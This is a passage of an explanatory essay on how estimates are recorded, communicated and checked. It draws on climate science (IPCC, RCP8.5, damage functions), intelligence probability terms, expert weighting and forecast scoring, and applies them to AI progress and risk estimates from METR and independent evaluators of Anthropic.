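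The IPCC tightened its procedures after the glacier error. Van der Sluijs et al. (2010) agree that reliable reports are essential, but think better procedures don't fix a bigger weakness, that dissent gets too little attention in reports written by consensus. In the glacier case, though, checking the citations would have been enough to catch the error.

### RCP8.5 and "business as usual"

To forecast temperatures, scientists also need to know how much carbon dioxide people will emit. Charney's panel deliberately left emissions out and asked only how the climate would respond to a given increase in carbon dioxide. Later modellers used standard scenarios, and the highest of the set introduced around 2011 was RCP8.5, in which human influence adds 8.5 watts of heating per square metre by 2100. Its designers placed it near the top of the published scenarios without climate policy, but many scientists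 and journalists called it "business as usual", as if it were the expected result of doing nothing new.

Hausfather and Glen Peters objected in Nature in 2020 that the scenario required the world to burn about five times as much coal by the end of the century. They thought this increasingly implausible and argued that presenting the worst case as the likely one could mislead planners and make people feel that action was hopeless.

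Christopher Schwalm and colleagues defended RCP8.5 later that year. They found that total carbon dioxide emissions from 2005 to 2020 were within 1% of the scenario, and considered it the best match for policies up to the middle of the century. Hausfather and Peters replied that this agreement depended on estimates of land-use emissions, and that fossil fuel emissions were already falling below the scenario. Another argument for keeping RCP8.5 is that forests and thawing ground might release more carbon than models project, so the air could reach similar concentrations with lower human emissions. The scenario is also useful to modellers because strong warming is easier to distinguish from natural variation.

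These arguments justify using RCP8.5 as a stress test, but not calling it "business as usual". In 2025 the UN Environment Programme estimated that current policies would lead to 2.8 °C of warming by 2100, while the IPCC's best estimate for the scenario that succeeded RCP8.5 is 4.4 °C. In the data behind its 2021 report, the IPCC labels RCP8.5 and its successor "very high-emissions scenarios", which describes the emissions they assume without implying that those emissions are likely.

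### The social cost of carbon

*The economics of climate change* (2022) defines the *social cost of carbon* as the discounted value of all future damage from emitting one unit of carbon today. To calculate it, economists need a *damage function*, which gives the share of the world's output that each amount of warming would destroy. The 2016 version of William Nordhaus's model, DICE, uses 0.236% × *T*², where *T* is the warming in degrees. In 2012 Martin Weitzman proposed a function that also includes a much steeper term, which he chose so that 6 °C of warming would halve output.

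| Warming | Output lost, Nordhaus | Output lost, Weitzman |
|---|---|---|
| 2 °C | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| 3 °C | 2.1% | 2.9% |
| 6 °C | 8.5% | 50% |

The two functions give almost the same damage at today's warming of about 1.4 °C, so experience so far can't show which is right. But the choice matters a lot for the social cost of carbon if there is a real chance of extreme warming. Wagner and Zeckhauser, in *Confronting Deep and Persistent Climate Uncertainty*, point out that uncertainty about climate sensitivity raises expected damage because damage grows faster than temperature. With Nordhaus's function, for instance, expected damage is 25% higher if warming is equally likely to be 1.5 or 4.5 °C than if it is certain to be 3 °C.

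In 2013 the economist Robert Pindyck argued that we can learn very little from integrated assessment models of climate change. He called their damage functions completely ad hoc, with no basis in theory or data, and said the models created an illusory "perception of knowledge and precision". He thought they were least useful for the catastrophic outcomes that matter most.

John Weyant replied that the models are valuable for comparing policies and showing which assumptions drive the results, even if their forecasts are imprecise. Gilbert Metcalf and James Stock stressed that regulators who weigh costs and benefits still need a figure, and wanted to improve the models instead of abandoning them. Leaving the social cost of carbon out of a calculation has the same effect as setting it to zero, which Pindyck doesn't want either. In 2019 he published an alternative that replaced the models' hidden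 judgements with explicit ones from a survey of experts. It gave at least $200 a tonne, or $80 to $100 after he removed outliers and kept only the more confident experts.

Later economists have based damage functions on more data. Kevin Rennert and colleagues calculated a cost of $185 a tonne of carbon dioxide in 2022, with a 90% range from $44 to $413. But a damage function based on more data can still be wrong. A 2024 paper by Maximilian Kotz and colleagues used statistics on past weather and economic growth to project very large losses, and a group of central banks adopted its damage function for their climate scenarios. Critics then found that removing one country, Uzbekistan, whose data were faulty, cut the projected loss in 2100 under high emissions from 62% to 23%. Kotz and colleagues retracted the paper in December 2025.

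Pindyck's criticism of the damage functions is convincing, but it applies less to the physics that links emissions to warming, which has passed many more tests than the economics that links warming to lost output. Van der Sluijs had already warned, in a 2006 discussion of environmental models (*Uncertainty, assumptions, and value commitments in the knowledge-base of complex environmental problems*), that people often ignore caveats when they take numbers from another discipline. A figure in dollars per tonne combines physics and economics, and a reader can't tell from it how much each contributes to the uncertainty.

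### Why temperature records still earn trust

Even the thermometer record depends on models, as Edwards showed in his history of climate data, and choices in those models affect other results. Before the IPCC's 2013 report, many researchers used a global temperature record that left gaps where there were few stations, including much of the Arctic. The Arctic warms faster than the rest of the world, so these gaps made global warming look smaller. Forster and colleagues think this partly explains why the estimates of climate sensitivity in that report that were based on recent warming were so low.

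Satellite temperature records also depend on models, because satellites detect microwaves from the air and scientists have to convert these into temperatures. In the 1990s, a record compiled by Roy Spencer and John Christy showed little or no warming of the lower atmosphere, which seemed to contradict climate models. Other researchers found that the calculation did not account for the satellites slowly losing height, and in 2005 they found a mistake in its correction for the time of day. The corrected record shows warming, so anyone who had automatically trusted the original record over the climate models because it was called a measurement would have been misled for years.

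The records earn trust because people have tested them by other methods. The physicist Richard Muller, who had doubted the official records, assembled a separate one from many more stations and found nearly the same warming. In 2013 Gilbert Compo and colleagues estimated land temperatures without land thermometers, mostly from air pressure and sea temperatures, and found a similar trend. Scientists can also compare the heat the Earth should have gained since 1971, which the IPCC puts at 340 zettajoules (a zettajoule is 10²¹ joules), with the 284 zettajoules they find, mostly in the oceans. The agreement is encouraging, but the range for the first figure is so wide, from 47 to 662, that the comparison is a weak test.

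Forecasts have also passed tests. Hausfather and colleagues examined 17 projections published between 1970 and 2007 and found that 10 matched the global warming that followed, or 14 after accounting for differences between assumed and actual emissions. *Global emergence of regional heatwave hotspots outpaces climate model simulations* (Kornhuber et al., 2024) reports that models have predicted average warming accurately, but that extreme heat is increasing faster in some regions than in the models.

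### Where AI forecasts differ

AI forecasters have nothing like this history of tests. METR introduced its time horizon measure only in 2025, and surveys of AI researchers mostly concern events that haven't happened. Forecasters also have no shared physical law that limits how fast AI's time horizon can grow. Climate models must all conserve energy, which limits how far they can disagree.

The IPCC could give the hot models less weight because it knew past temperatures. It is hard to do the same for AI without such constraints. Someone who pools experts' probabilities of an AI catastrophe has no past catastrophes to weight them by, and an ordinary average gives every answer equal weight, which is a kind of model democracy. The lines of evidence about AI are also less independent. Errors in ice-age data have little to do with errors in modern thermometers, whereas several of the AI Futures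 Project's estimates for 2027 depend on information about one company.

Outsiders can check much more in climate science than in AI safety. Anyone can download the seven data files used in the IPCC's summary of the evidence on climate sensitivity (*Input data for Figure 7.18*, 2023), and public archives hold the climate models' results. METR also publishes its time horizon data, but not the evidence that Anthropic redacted.

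Governments have borrowed part of the IPCC's approach for the *International AI Safety Report*. Pearce and Mahony (2023) caution that transferring the IPCC's approach to other fields can be problematic without a detailed analysis of its role in science and politics. A panel that summarises the evidence on AI can't supply decades of observations like those that allowed climate scientists to narrow the range for climate sensitivity.

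AI forecasters have one advantage over climate scientists, because some of their predictions can be proved wrong quickly. Carbon dioxide is only about halfway to doubling, and the full warming will take centuries after that. Cotra's forecast of AI's longest time horizon for the end of 2026 looked much too low within two months, and the AI Futures Project's forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 will soon be checked too. Such results can show who is good at predicting AI's abilities, but they provide much less evidence about who is right on the chance of extinction, just as an accurate temperature forecast doesn't confirm an economist's damage function.

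## Ways of recording the basis of a number beside it

Anyone can check Cotra's forecast of AI's longest time horizon because Cotra published the quantity, the date and the reasoning together. Most estimates circulate with much less information. In 1979 the US nuclear regulator told its staff to send the main critique with every copy of the *Reactor Safety Study*, but a separate document is easy to leave out. Other organisations have tried to put the basis of a number in the same line, sentence or table as the number.

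### NUSAP

Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz, who study the use of science in policy, proposed giving every number five parts: numeral, unit, spread, assessment and pedigree (NUSAP). The first three are familiar, and *The NUSAP Categories* (Funtowicz and Ravetz, 1990) discusses them together. For the imaginary town's flood wall, they are 6, "% a year" and "1 to 17". The assessment is a judgement of how reliable the figure is, such as the 95% attached to that interval, or a word like "optimistic". The pedigree describes how people produced the number and what their colleagues think of it.

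According to PBL's *Toolcatalogus*, a guide from the Dutch environmental assessment agency, the spread covers statistical inexactness, while the pedigree can expose weaknesses that border on ignorance. Funtowicz and Ravetz score the pedigree of research results with this table:

| Score | Theory | Data | Acceptance by peers | Consensus among colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Established theory | Experiments | Total | All but cranks |
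| 3 | Model based on theory | Historical or field data | High | All but rebels |
| 2 | Computational model | Calculated data | Medium | Competing schools |
| 1 | Statistical processing | Educated guesses | Low | Embryonic field |
| 0 | Definitions | Uneducated guesses | None | No opinion |

METR puts Anthropic's recent growth in benchmark scores at 1.9 times its earlier growth, and that ratio would probably get a 3 for data. Its figure of 80% for AI's share of the acceleration would get a 1, because METR calls it a guess. News stories often give the two figures a sentence apart without indicating that one is better supported than the other.

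Costanza and Funtowicz (1992) extended the idea to calculations. They graded each input, from statistically valid estimates down to informed guesses, and gave rules for carrying the grades through the arithmetic. Their example was an estimate of the economic value of wetlands that combined several models with data of very uneven quality. Cost-benefit analyses of AI policy also combine inputs of uneven quality. If a product took the grade of its weakest input, a benefit calculated from wage data and an expert's guess at the risk of extinction would be graded as a guess, even if it was reported to many digits.

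Scoring takes time, and a large model can have hundreds of inputs. When Van der Sluijs and colleagues applied NUSAP to a Dutch energy model, they first worked out which inputs affected the result most and concentrated on those. People also like to average the scores, which can hide important differences between them. An estimate that scores 4, 4, 0 and 0 has the same average as one that scores 2 in every column, although nobody accepts the first estimate despite its excellent theory and data.

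NUSAP records more about a number than any of the other formats here, but most of that information is likely to be lost when the number is quoted. A reporter who writes "6% a year" has copied only two of the five parts. Even if the reporter also copied the pedigree scores, a reader without the table could not interpret them.

### The IPCC's two scales

The IPCC uses ordinary words with fixed meanings. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out one scale for *likelihood* and another for *confidence*. Likelihood is the probability of an outcome. "Likely" means at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90% and "exceptionally unlikely" at most 1%. Confidence is how far the report authors trust a finding, on five levels from very low to very high. They choose the level from how good the evidence is and how well different sources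 agree.

The two scales used to overlap. Under the rules for the 2007 report, confidence was also a probability, and "high confidence" meant about an 8 in 10 chance of being correct. The mistaken sentence about the Himalayan glaciers used a level from the confidence scale, "very high", to describe the *likelihood* of their disappearance.

The IPCC also requires its authors to write a *traceable account*. The IPCC's *Annex A* (2017), which compares the old and new rules, explains that authors must evaluate the evidence and agreement for every key finding and set out that evaluation in their chapter. In the 2021 summary for policymakers, the best estimate of climate sensitivity is 3 °C, with a "likely range of 2.5°C to 4°C (high confidence)", and the paragraph ends with the numbers of the sections that explain it, so a reader who doubts the range can quickly find the evidence.

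Hundreds of IPCC authors have to apply the same vocabulary to thousands of findings, which takes a lot of work, and they don't always apply it well. The InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, reviewed the IPCC's procedures in 2010 and found that some statements were too vague to refute easily. It also found that authors had expressed high confidence in some statements with little evidence behind them, so a label can make a weak claim look as if someone has checked it.

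The IPCC makes the likelihood term part of the sentence, so it stays when a finding is quoted. The confidence level is in brackets, where an editor can delete it without changing the grammar, and the section numbers are hardly ever quoted. The definition of "likely" is also lost, since newspaper readers don't know that it means a probability of at least 66%.

### Likelihood and confidence in intelligence reports

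In 1951 American intelligence analysts warned that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped produce the estimate, had meant a probability of about 65%. His colleagues had all agreed to the wording, but when he asked what they had meant by it, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

American analysts now have to use defined terms. ODNI's *ICD 203, Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, gives seven bands of probability, each with two permitted names. Its bands differ from the IPCC's:

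| Probability | Intelligence analysts' term | IPCC's term |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38% (median of the tournament's superforecasters for extinction from AI) | None, since the lowest band starts at 1% | Exceptionally unlikely |
| 3% (median of its AI experts) | Almost no chance | Very unlikely |
| 12% | Very unlikely | Unlikely |
| 60% | Likely | About as likely as not |
| 85% | Very likely | Likely |

The directive was not designed for extinction risks. If Hubinger's "more than 10%" meant 12%, an analyst following the directive would have to call human extinction within a decade "very unlikely", which many readers would take as a reason not to worry. For a disaster this large, the number is much more useful than a term that describes only the probability.

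Analysts are not allowed to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. According to the National Intelligence University, senior readers' questions had shown that the combination confused them. For example, "We have low confidence that an attack is very likely" could mean that an attack is improbable, or that it is probable but the sources are poor.

Putting an estimate and its confidence level in separate sentences makes a report clearer to someone who reads all of it, but it makes the confidence level easier to lose, because someone can quote the estimate without it. In February 2023 a Wall Street Journal headline reported that the US Energy Department now considered a laboratory leak the most likely origin of COVID-19. Only the article itself said that the department had reached this judgement with "low confidence".

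Some of the directive's other rules are more useful for AI estimates. Analysts have to distinguish information from assumptions, explain what follows if an important assumption is wrong, and say how a judgement differs from earlier ones. Where appropriate, they also name indicators that would change their minds. A forecaster who followed these rules would have to say which results in 2027 would count against a prediction of a Superhuman AI Researcher.

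ODNI requires yearly training for analysts and regular reviews of what they write, but compliance is hard to score. Van Gelder (2019), in *the odni rating scale issues abound*, asked whether the reviewers' rating scale is reliable and valid. The same year, Alexandru Marcoci and colleagues published a study in which 15 trained people rated 64 reports on hypothetical problems against criteria based on the directive. Raters often disagreed, so individual scores had poor reliability. Pooled scores were much more consistent, and the researchers recommended at least three raters per report, which triples the work of checking.

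### STREAM and other checklists

AI developers publish most of their safety test results in *model reports*, documents that accompany a new model. These reports often lacked the details outsiders would need to judge a test's quality, so McCaslin and colleagues wrote *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a checklist for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It lists 28 criteria in six categories, which include how the test relates to a real threat, how hard the developer tried to get the model to do its best, and how people or other models score on the same test. It also gives examples of reporting that McCaslin and colleagues consider exemplary.

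*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares the STREAM standard with the spring 2025 reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each report contained useful details that the others lacked, but all three were weak on example test questions and exact testing conditions. The companies wrote these reports before STREAM existed, so the comparison provides a baseline but can't show whether developers follow the standard.

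Medicine has used reporting checklists for longer. The CONSORT statement of 1996 lists what authors should report about a randomised trial, and many journals have endorsed it. In 2012 Lucy Turner and colleagues reviewed 50 evaluations covering more than 16,000 trials. Reporting was more complete in endorsing journals on 25 of 27 measures, but the difference was statistically significant for only five. The largest difference was that authors in endorsing journals were 81% more likely to explain adequately how they had kept upcoming treatment assignments secret. Endorsing journals may have been more careful anyway, so the checklist probably doesn't account for all of the improvement.

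A checklist of this kind helps experts who go back to the report and find the sample size there, but it does little for readers who see the number quoted elsewhere. Developers may also have good reasons to withhold some of the details, since example test questions about weapons can themselves be dangerous.

### What readers take in

Readers often misunderstand probability words even when they can look up the definitions. David Budescu and colleagues (2009) had 223 people read sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report and say what probabilities they thought the IPCC intended. Their answers differed significantly from the official definitions, even when they had the table of definitions available. In 2014 Budescu and colleagues repeated the test with about 11,000 people in 24 countries. People read the terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, so they took "very likely" to mean a substantially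 lower probability. Putting the numerical range beside the word in each sentence brought their answers closer to the definitions across samples and languages.

Bonnie Wintle and colleagues (2019) ran a similar experiment with 924 people, using the intelligence analysts' terms.

| How people could see the official range | Result |
|---|---|
| Not at all | 32% of interpretations agreed with the official meaning |
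| In a table that opened with a click, or in a note under the cursor | Little better |
| In brackets beside the word | 66% agreed |

A definition therefore needs to be in the same sentence as the term it defines, which favours writing "very unlikely (5–20%)" over using NUSAP's codes or the IPCC's table of terms. But a third of the interpretations were still wrong even when the range was printed beside the term.

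Many communicators worry that admitting uncertainty will reduce the public's trust in them. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020) tested this in five experiments with 5,780 people, one of them on the BBC News website. People read facts on subjects such as immigration and global warming, stated with or without uncertainty. Those shown the uncertainty noticed it, but their trust in the number and its source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words instead of a numerical range. METR and the IPCC therefore probably lose little trust by publishing ranges. The result may not extend to elicited probabilities of extinction, where a reader learns that experts disagree by a factor of 100 about something no one can check.

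Participants in all of these experiments were shown the qualification. Rachel Adams and colleagues (2019), from the Cardiff University group that had studied exaggeration in press releases, tested whether qualifications reach the public at all. They took 312 health research press releases from nine press offices and proposed changes to randomly chosen ones. Some changes made the headline and main claim match the strength of the evidence, for example by replacing "causes" with "may cause". Others added a separate statement about what the study could not show.

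| Outcome in 2,257 news stories | As randomly assigned | By what the releases actually said |
|---|---|---|
| Headline matches the evidence | 56% with the change, 52% without | 60% and 32% |
| Story includes a caveat about cause and effect | 15% and 10% | 20% and 0% |

Press offices didn't always accept the changes, so the differences in the middle column are small. The differences in the last column are larger, but the groups compared there are no longer random. Even in that column, about four fifths of the stories omitted the separate caveat. Reporters kept a qualification more often when it was part of the claim, although the two rows measure different things and can't be compared exactly. The more cautious releases got about as much coverage as the others.

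### A record for "about twice as fast"

METR's estimate of Anthropic's progress is a good test case because its basis is complicated and most people encountered it in a single sentence. The details in the record below come mainly from Bot Mutiny's summary.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | How fast is Anthropic improving its models at well-specified tasks, compared with March 2024 to October 2025? |
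| Value | About twice as fast |
| Range | 1.3 to 3 times would not have surprised METR; no probability stated |
| Kind of number | Judgement by most of the team |
| Calculation behind it | Benchmark scores growing 1.9 times as fast (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8); other analyses give 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Other evidence | About 15 interviews; data on computing power, staff numbers and AI use |
| Missing | Most of the evidence METR found most informative, which Anthropic redacted |
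| Could be too high if | Anthropic's earlier progress was unusually slow |
| Author and date | METR, 5 November 2026 |
| Interests | No payment, but free use of Anthropic's models; one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic |

A colleague without the conflict reviewed that team member's work. METR also acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. None of this shows that the estimate is biased, but a reader who has to trust METR about the redacted evidence has reason to want the information in the last field.

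The record takes about 150 words, too many for a news summary. The quantity, range, conditions and author fit into one sentence:

*METR judged in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times) as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.*

This sentence has 30 words, only two more than the summary of AP's story that Scripps News published. The verb "judged" shows what kind of number this is and takes up the same space as "found". The sentence still omits the redactions. If there is room for ten more words, they should probably be "Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative."

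An editor can still delete the bracketed text. Writing only "1.3 to 3 times as fast" would prevent that, but it would make two numbers that METR described as unsurprising look like firm limits. The kind of task and the comparison period are safer because they are built into the sentence, which an editor would have to rewrite to remove them.

### When a label adds precision

When a format has fixed fields, people are tempted to fill all of them. An author who followed the IPCC's rules and called METR's range of 1.3 to 3 a "likely range" would be inventing a probability of at least 66%. Mowshowitz made the same mistake by labelling the range a "CI". In NUSAP, someone who averages four rough scores and reports a pedigree of 0.44 makes a set of opinions look like an instrument reading. A record should therefore allow "not stated" as an entry.

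Leaving out the numbers and using only vague words, which some people consider more honest, can discard real information. Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues (2018) took 888,328 forecasts from a geopolitical forecasting tournament and rounded the percentages into a few broad categories, including the seven that intelligence analysts use. Rounding consistently made the forecasts less accurate. But those forecasts were about events whose outcomes became known fairly soon, and there is no similar evidence that a forecaster can tell a 3% chance of extinction from a 4% one.

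## Ways of checking an estimate before it is relied on

An estimate can be badly wrong even when its origins are fully documented. The virologists' forecast for Active Site's novices had a clear question, date and group of respondents, but only the trial showed that it was far too high. Many estimates of AI risk will never be tested this way, or will be tested too late, so anyone who wants to rely on them has to look for errors beforehand.

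### Weighting experts by how they do on known questions

Roger Cooke, a mathematician then at Delft University of Technology, devised the *classical model*, a method for testing experts before using their answers. The experts answer about ten *seed questions* from their own field, whose answers the organisers know but the experts don't. For each question, an expert gives a median, a value they think the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, and a value they think it has a 5% chance of exceeding.

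These values divide the possible answers into four bins. Over many questions, the truth should land in them 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. Cooke measures an expert's departure from this pattern with

*I* = Σ *s*ᵢ ln(*s*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ)

where *p*ᵢ is the expected share for a bin and *s*ᵢ is the share that actually landed there. If a well-calibrated expert answers *N* questions, 2*NI* roughly follows a known distribution (chi-squared with three degrees of freedom). The organisers can therefore calculate how often such an expert would do at least this badly by chance, and that probability is the calibration score. They multiply it by an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges, and give each expert a weight in proportion to the product. Experts whose calibration is below a cut-off get no weight.

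The table shows three imaginary experts who have answered ten seed questions, with a cut-off of 0.05.

| Expert | True values in the four bins | Calibration | Information | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.8 | 57% |
| B | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 0.31 | 1.6 | 43% |
| C | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 2.5 | 0% |

The truth fell outside six of Expert C's ten ranges, though each should have had a 90% chance of containing it. C still sounds the most precise, and an ordinary average would have given C's answers a third of the weight.

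In 2017 Abigail Colson and Cooke compared Cooke's weights with equal weights in 33 professional studies, scoring each by calibration multiplied by information. Cooke's weights did better in 32 studies, but that test used the same questions that had set the weights. When they set the weights with 80% of the seed questions and tested them on the rest, Cooke's weights did better in 26 studies, which would happen by luck only about once in 1,000 times. On the questions left out, Cooke's weights gave answers that were about twice as informative as the equally weighted ones, but their calibration score was only about 75% as high. These narrower but somewhat less reliable ranges may suit someone planning a budget, but equal weights could be the wiser choice for a safety decision that depends on the worst plausible value.

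Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe argued in 2015 that unequal weights are unlikely to bring much benefit, because it is so hard to construct a valid test of expertise. Ten questions is also a short test, and with a cut-off of 0.05, about one in 20 perfectly calibrated experts would lose all their weight by chance. For AI, the method fits the middle steps of a risk model best. Organisers could use unpublished trial results as seed questions for biosecurity experts and then ask about the next trial, but nobody has similar seed questions for human extinction.

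### Scoring forecasts when the answer arrives

The usual score for a yes-or-no forecast is the *Brier score*, (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. Metaculus's 34% for a Russian invasion of Ukraine scores 0.44, and its 70% two months later scores 0.09. A forecaster who believes the chance is *q* but states *p* expects to score *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which is smallest when *p* = *q*, so the score rewards honesty. Average scores are comparable only on the same questions, since anyone can get an excellent score on easy ones, such as whether it will rain in a desert tomorrow.

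Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked 18 months of AI forecasts. Most were forecasts of quantities, so Todd mainly compared their medians and ranges with what happened.

| Quantity or event | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, at the end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, at the end of 2026 | Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
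| Longest 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | Most forecasters: 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI at the end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | AI researchers' median: about 2054 | September 2026 |

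Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had put the chance of the mathematical result by December 2027 at 7%, which gives a Brier score of 0.86.

The general direction is hard to dispute, but the review probably makes forecasters look somewhat worse than they were. In October 2026 Todd could already see when a forecast for December was too low, but one that looked too high still had two months to come true. Todd's own median of $225 billion for AI companies' revenue, for example, may turn out too high. The errors were also related, because Todd explains that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the previous year's faster trend would last, and a forecaster who guessed wrong would be too low on nearly every benchmark. Of Todd's five formal forecasts, three were within the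 stated range or on course to be, and two were far too low. If these were meant as 80% ranges, a well-calibrated forecaster would miss two or more out of five about a quarter of the time, even if the questions were independent.

Other forecasters did better over a shorter period. Epoch AI compared median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results. On FrontierMath, the forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%. On a test of simple computer use, the forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. The forecast for Cybench, a test of hacking skill, was 20 points too low. This group's FrontierMath forecast was higher than Todd's forecast for a year later, so a claim about "almost everyone" depends on whose forecasts a reviewer collects.

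Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, although people misjudged what AI could do over the same months. This is a reason for caution about estimates of extinction risk, which depend on a long series of consequences as well as on AI's abilities.

The experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 if progress is rapid and 1% if it is slow. Someone who accepts both figures and thinks the two scenarios equally likely has an overall estimate of 3%. If recent results persuade them that rapid progress is four times as likely as slow progress, their estimate rises to 4.2%, and certainty about rapid progress would raise it only to 5%. The results don't test the 5% or the 1%, which are the figures people disagree about.

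In 2025 the institute scored the short-range questions from its 2022 tournament and looked for a link between accuracy and estimates of existential risk. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did that July. But participants who had forecast more accurately did not give systematically higher or lower estimates of existential risk. The long-range questions won't settle the matter either. Nobody could score those forecasts if humanity died out, and if it survives to 2100, the tournament experts' 3% will score 0.0009 and the superforecasters' 0.38% will score 0.00001, which is almost the same.

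### Changing the assumptions and asking who chose them

An analyst can check a modelled estimate by changing the model's inputs and seeing how far the result moves, as Barry did with METR's time horizons. Many analysts change one input at a time, which can miss the combinations that matter. If a disaster happens only when two monitors both fail, an analyst who tests each failure separately, with the other monitor working perfectly, will find no disaster. In 2019, Andrea Saltelli, a specialist in such tests, and colleagues reviewed highly cited papers and found that 42% did not explore their inputs properly.

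A better method varies all the inputs together and calculates how much of the variance in the result each one explains. For an input *X* and a result *Y*, this share is

*S* = Var(E[*Y*|*X*])/Var(*Y*)

Before paying for a study of one input, it is useful to calculate how much the study could narrow the estimate. In the earlier example of yearly damage from a cyberattack, the number of attempts, their success rate and the damage per success were each uncertain by a factor of four either way. If they are independent, each accounts for a third of the variance on a logarithmic scale, so even a perfect study of the success rate would narrow the 90% interval only from $0.9–110 million to about $1.4–71 million.

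These calculations can't show the effect of an assumption that nobody varied. Kwa estimates that coding agents more than double researchers' output at Anthropic, but every version of the estimate assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025. If each line is now worth a quarter as much, the reported eightfold increase in code amounts to a doubling, and total research output less than doubles because coding is only part of research. Kwa states this assumption and adds that Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did.

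Saltelli and colleagues proposed *sensitivity auditing* in 2013 to address questions outside the model. An auditor looks for assumptions that the modellers never stated, asks who chose them and who benefits, and checks whether someone understated the uncertainty of the inputs to make the output look more precise. The auditor also asks whether the model answers the right question. In an earlier critique, Saltelli and Béatrice d'Hombres had argued that the Stern Review's sensitivity analysis could not show that its conclusions were robust, because the result depended too heavily on disputed assumptions. Auditing produces no score, so two auditors may disagree, and an opponent can ask the same hostile questions of any model.

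An audit in 1984 showed how heavily a model's results can depend on its modellers' assumptions. The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, a research centre near Vienna, had published global energy scenarios to 2030, based on linked computer models and several years of work by a large international team. Bill Keepin, a physicist who had worked there, calculated the future energy supply by hand from the models' inputs and got nearly the same answers. The model chose the cheapest fuels within limits the modellers set, so those limits largely determined the result. Small changes in assumed costs could also change which fuels were cheaper and abruptly alter the mix. Keepin and the sociologist Brian Wynne wrote in *Nature* that the projections were highly unstable and based on "informal guesswork".

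The project's leader, Wolf Häfele, published a rebuttal. A model that largely returns its inputs can still help people check whether their assumptions are consistent with each other, but it adds no evidence that the assumptions are true. Keepin's test is easy to repeat on other forecasts. If a reader can reproduce a forecast of AI's arrival with a short hand calculation from one chosen growth rate, the thousands of simulated runs behind it are no reason to trust it more.

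### Letting outsiders read private evidence

Keepin could test the energy model because he had worked where it was kept. Outsiders usually need an AI developer's permission to check its estimates. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving METR what it calls employee-like access. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that six METR staff can use nearly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk team, and that Anthropic can't veto publication of their risk analysis.

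Anthropic can still redact non-public information. Under the approach METR published the same month, METR may disclose whether any finding depends significantly on the redacted material. Its November assessment of Anthropic's progress included a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. METR noted that some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what they were meant to protect.

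With this kind of disclosure, the reader knows that most of the best evidence for "about twice as fast" is outside METR's benchmark chart, which might otherwise be mistaken for the main support. But the reader still has to trust that METR interpreted that evidence well, that Anthropic showed METR a fair selection, and that the redactions protect trade secrets, as Anthropic says, and not the company's reputation. METR has seen the evidence, so it is well placed to judge the redactions. A second team with the same access could test METR's interpretation.

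A report may have no redactions because it contains less private information. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review. Anthropic redacted nothing and the conclusions did not change, but the reviewers had read only the company's internal report. The November team had seen far more material that Anthropic might want to remove.

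Reviews also differ in whether they cover a report's omissions. METR (2026) read an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and discussed the redactions. In its review of the February report on automated R&D, METR tried to mark the conclusions that drew on non-public evidence but did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

An evaluator's independence depends partly on who pays it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR took no payment, but Anthropic still chooses its own evaluators. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, suggests that such arrangements matter. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) assigned some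 auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and subjected them to surprise checks. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the effect came from payment alone. AI evaluation doesn't yet have a central fund or random assignment.

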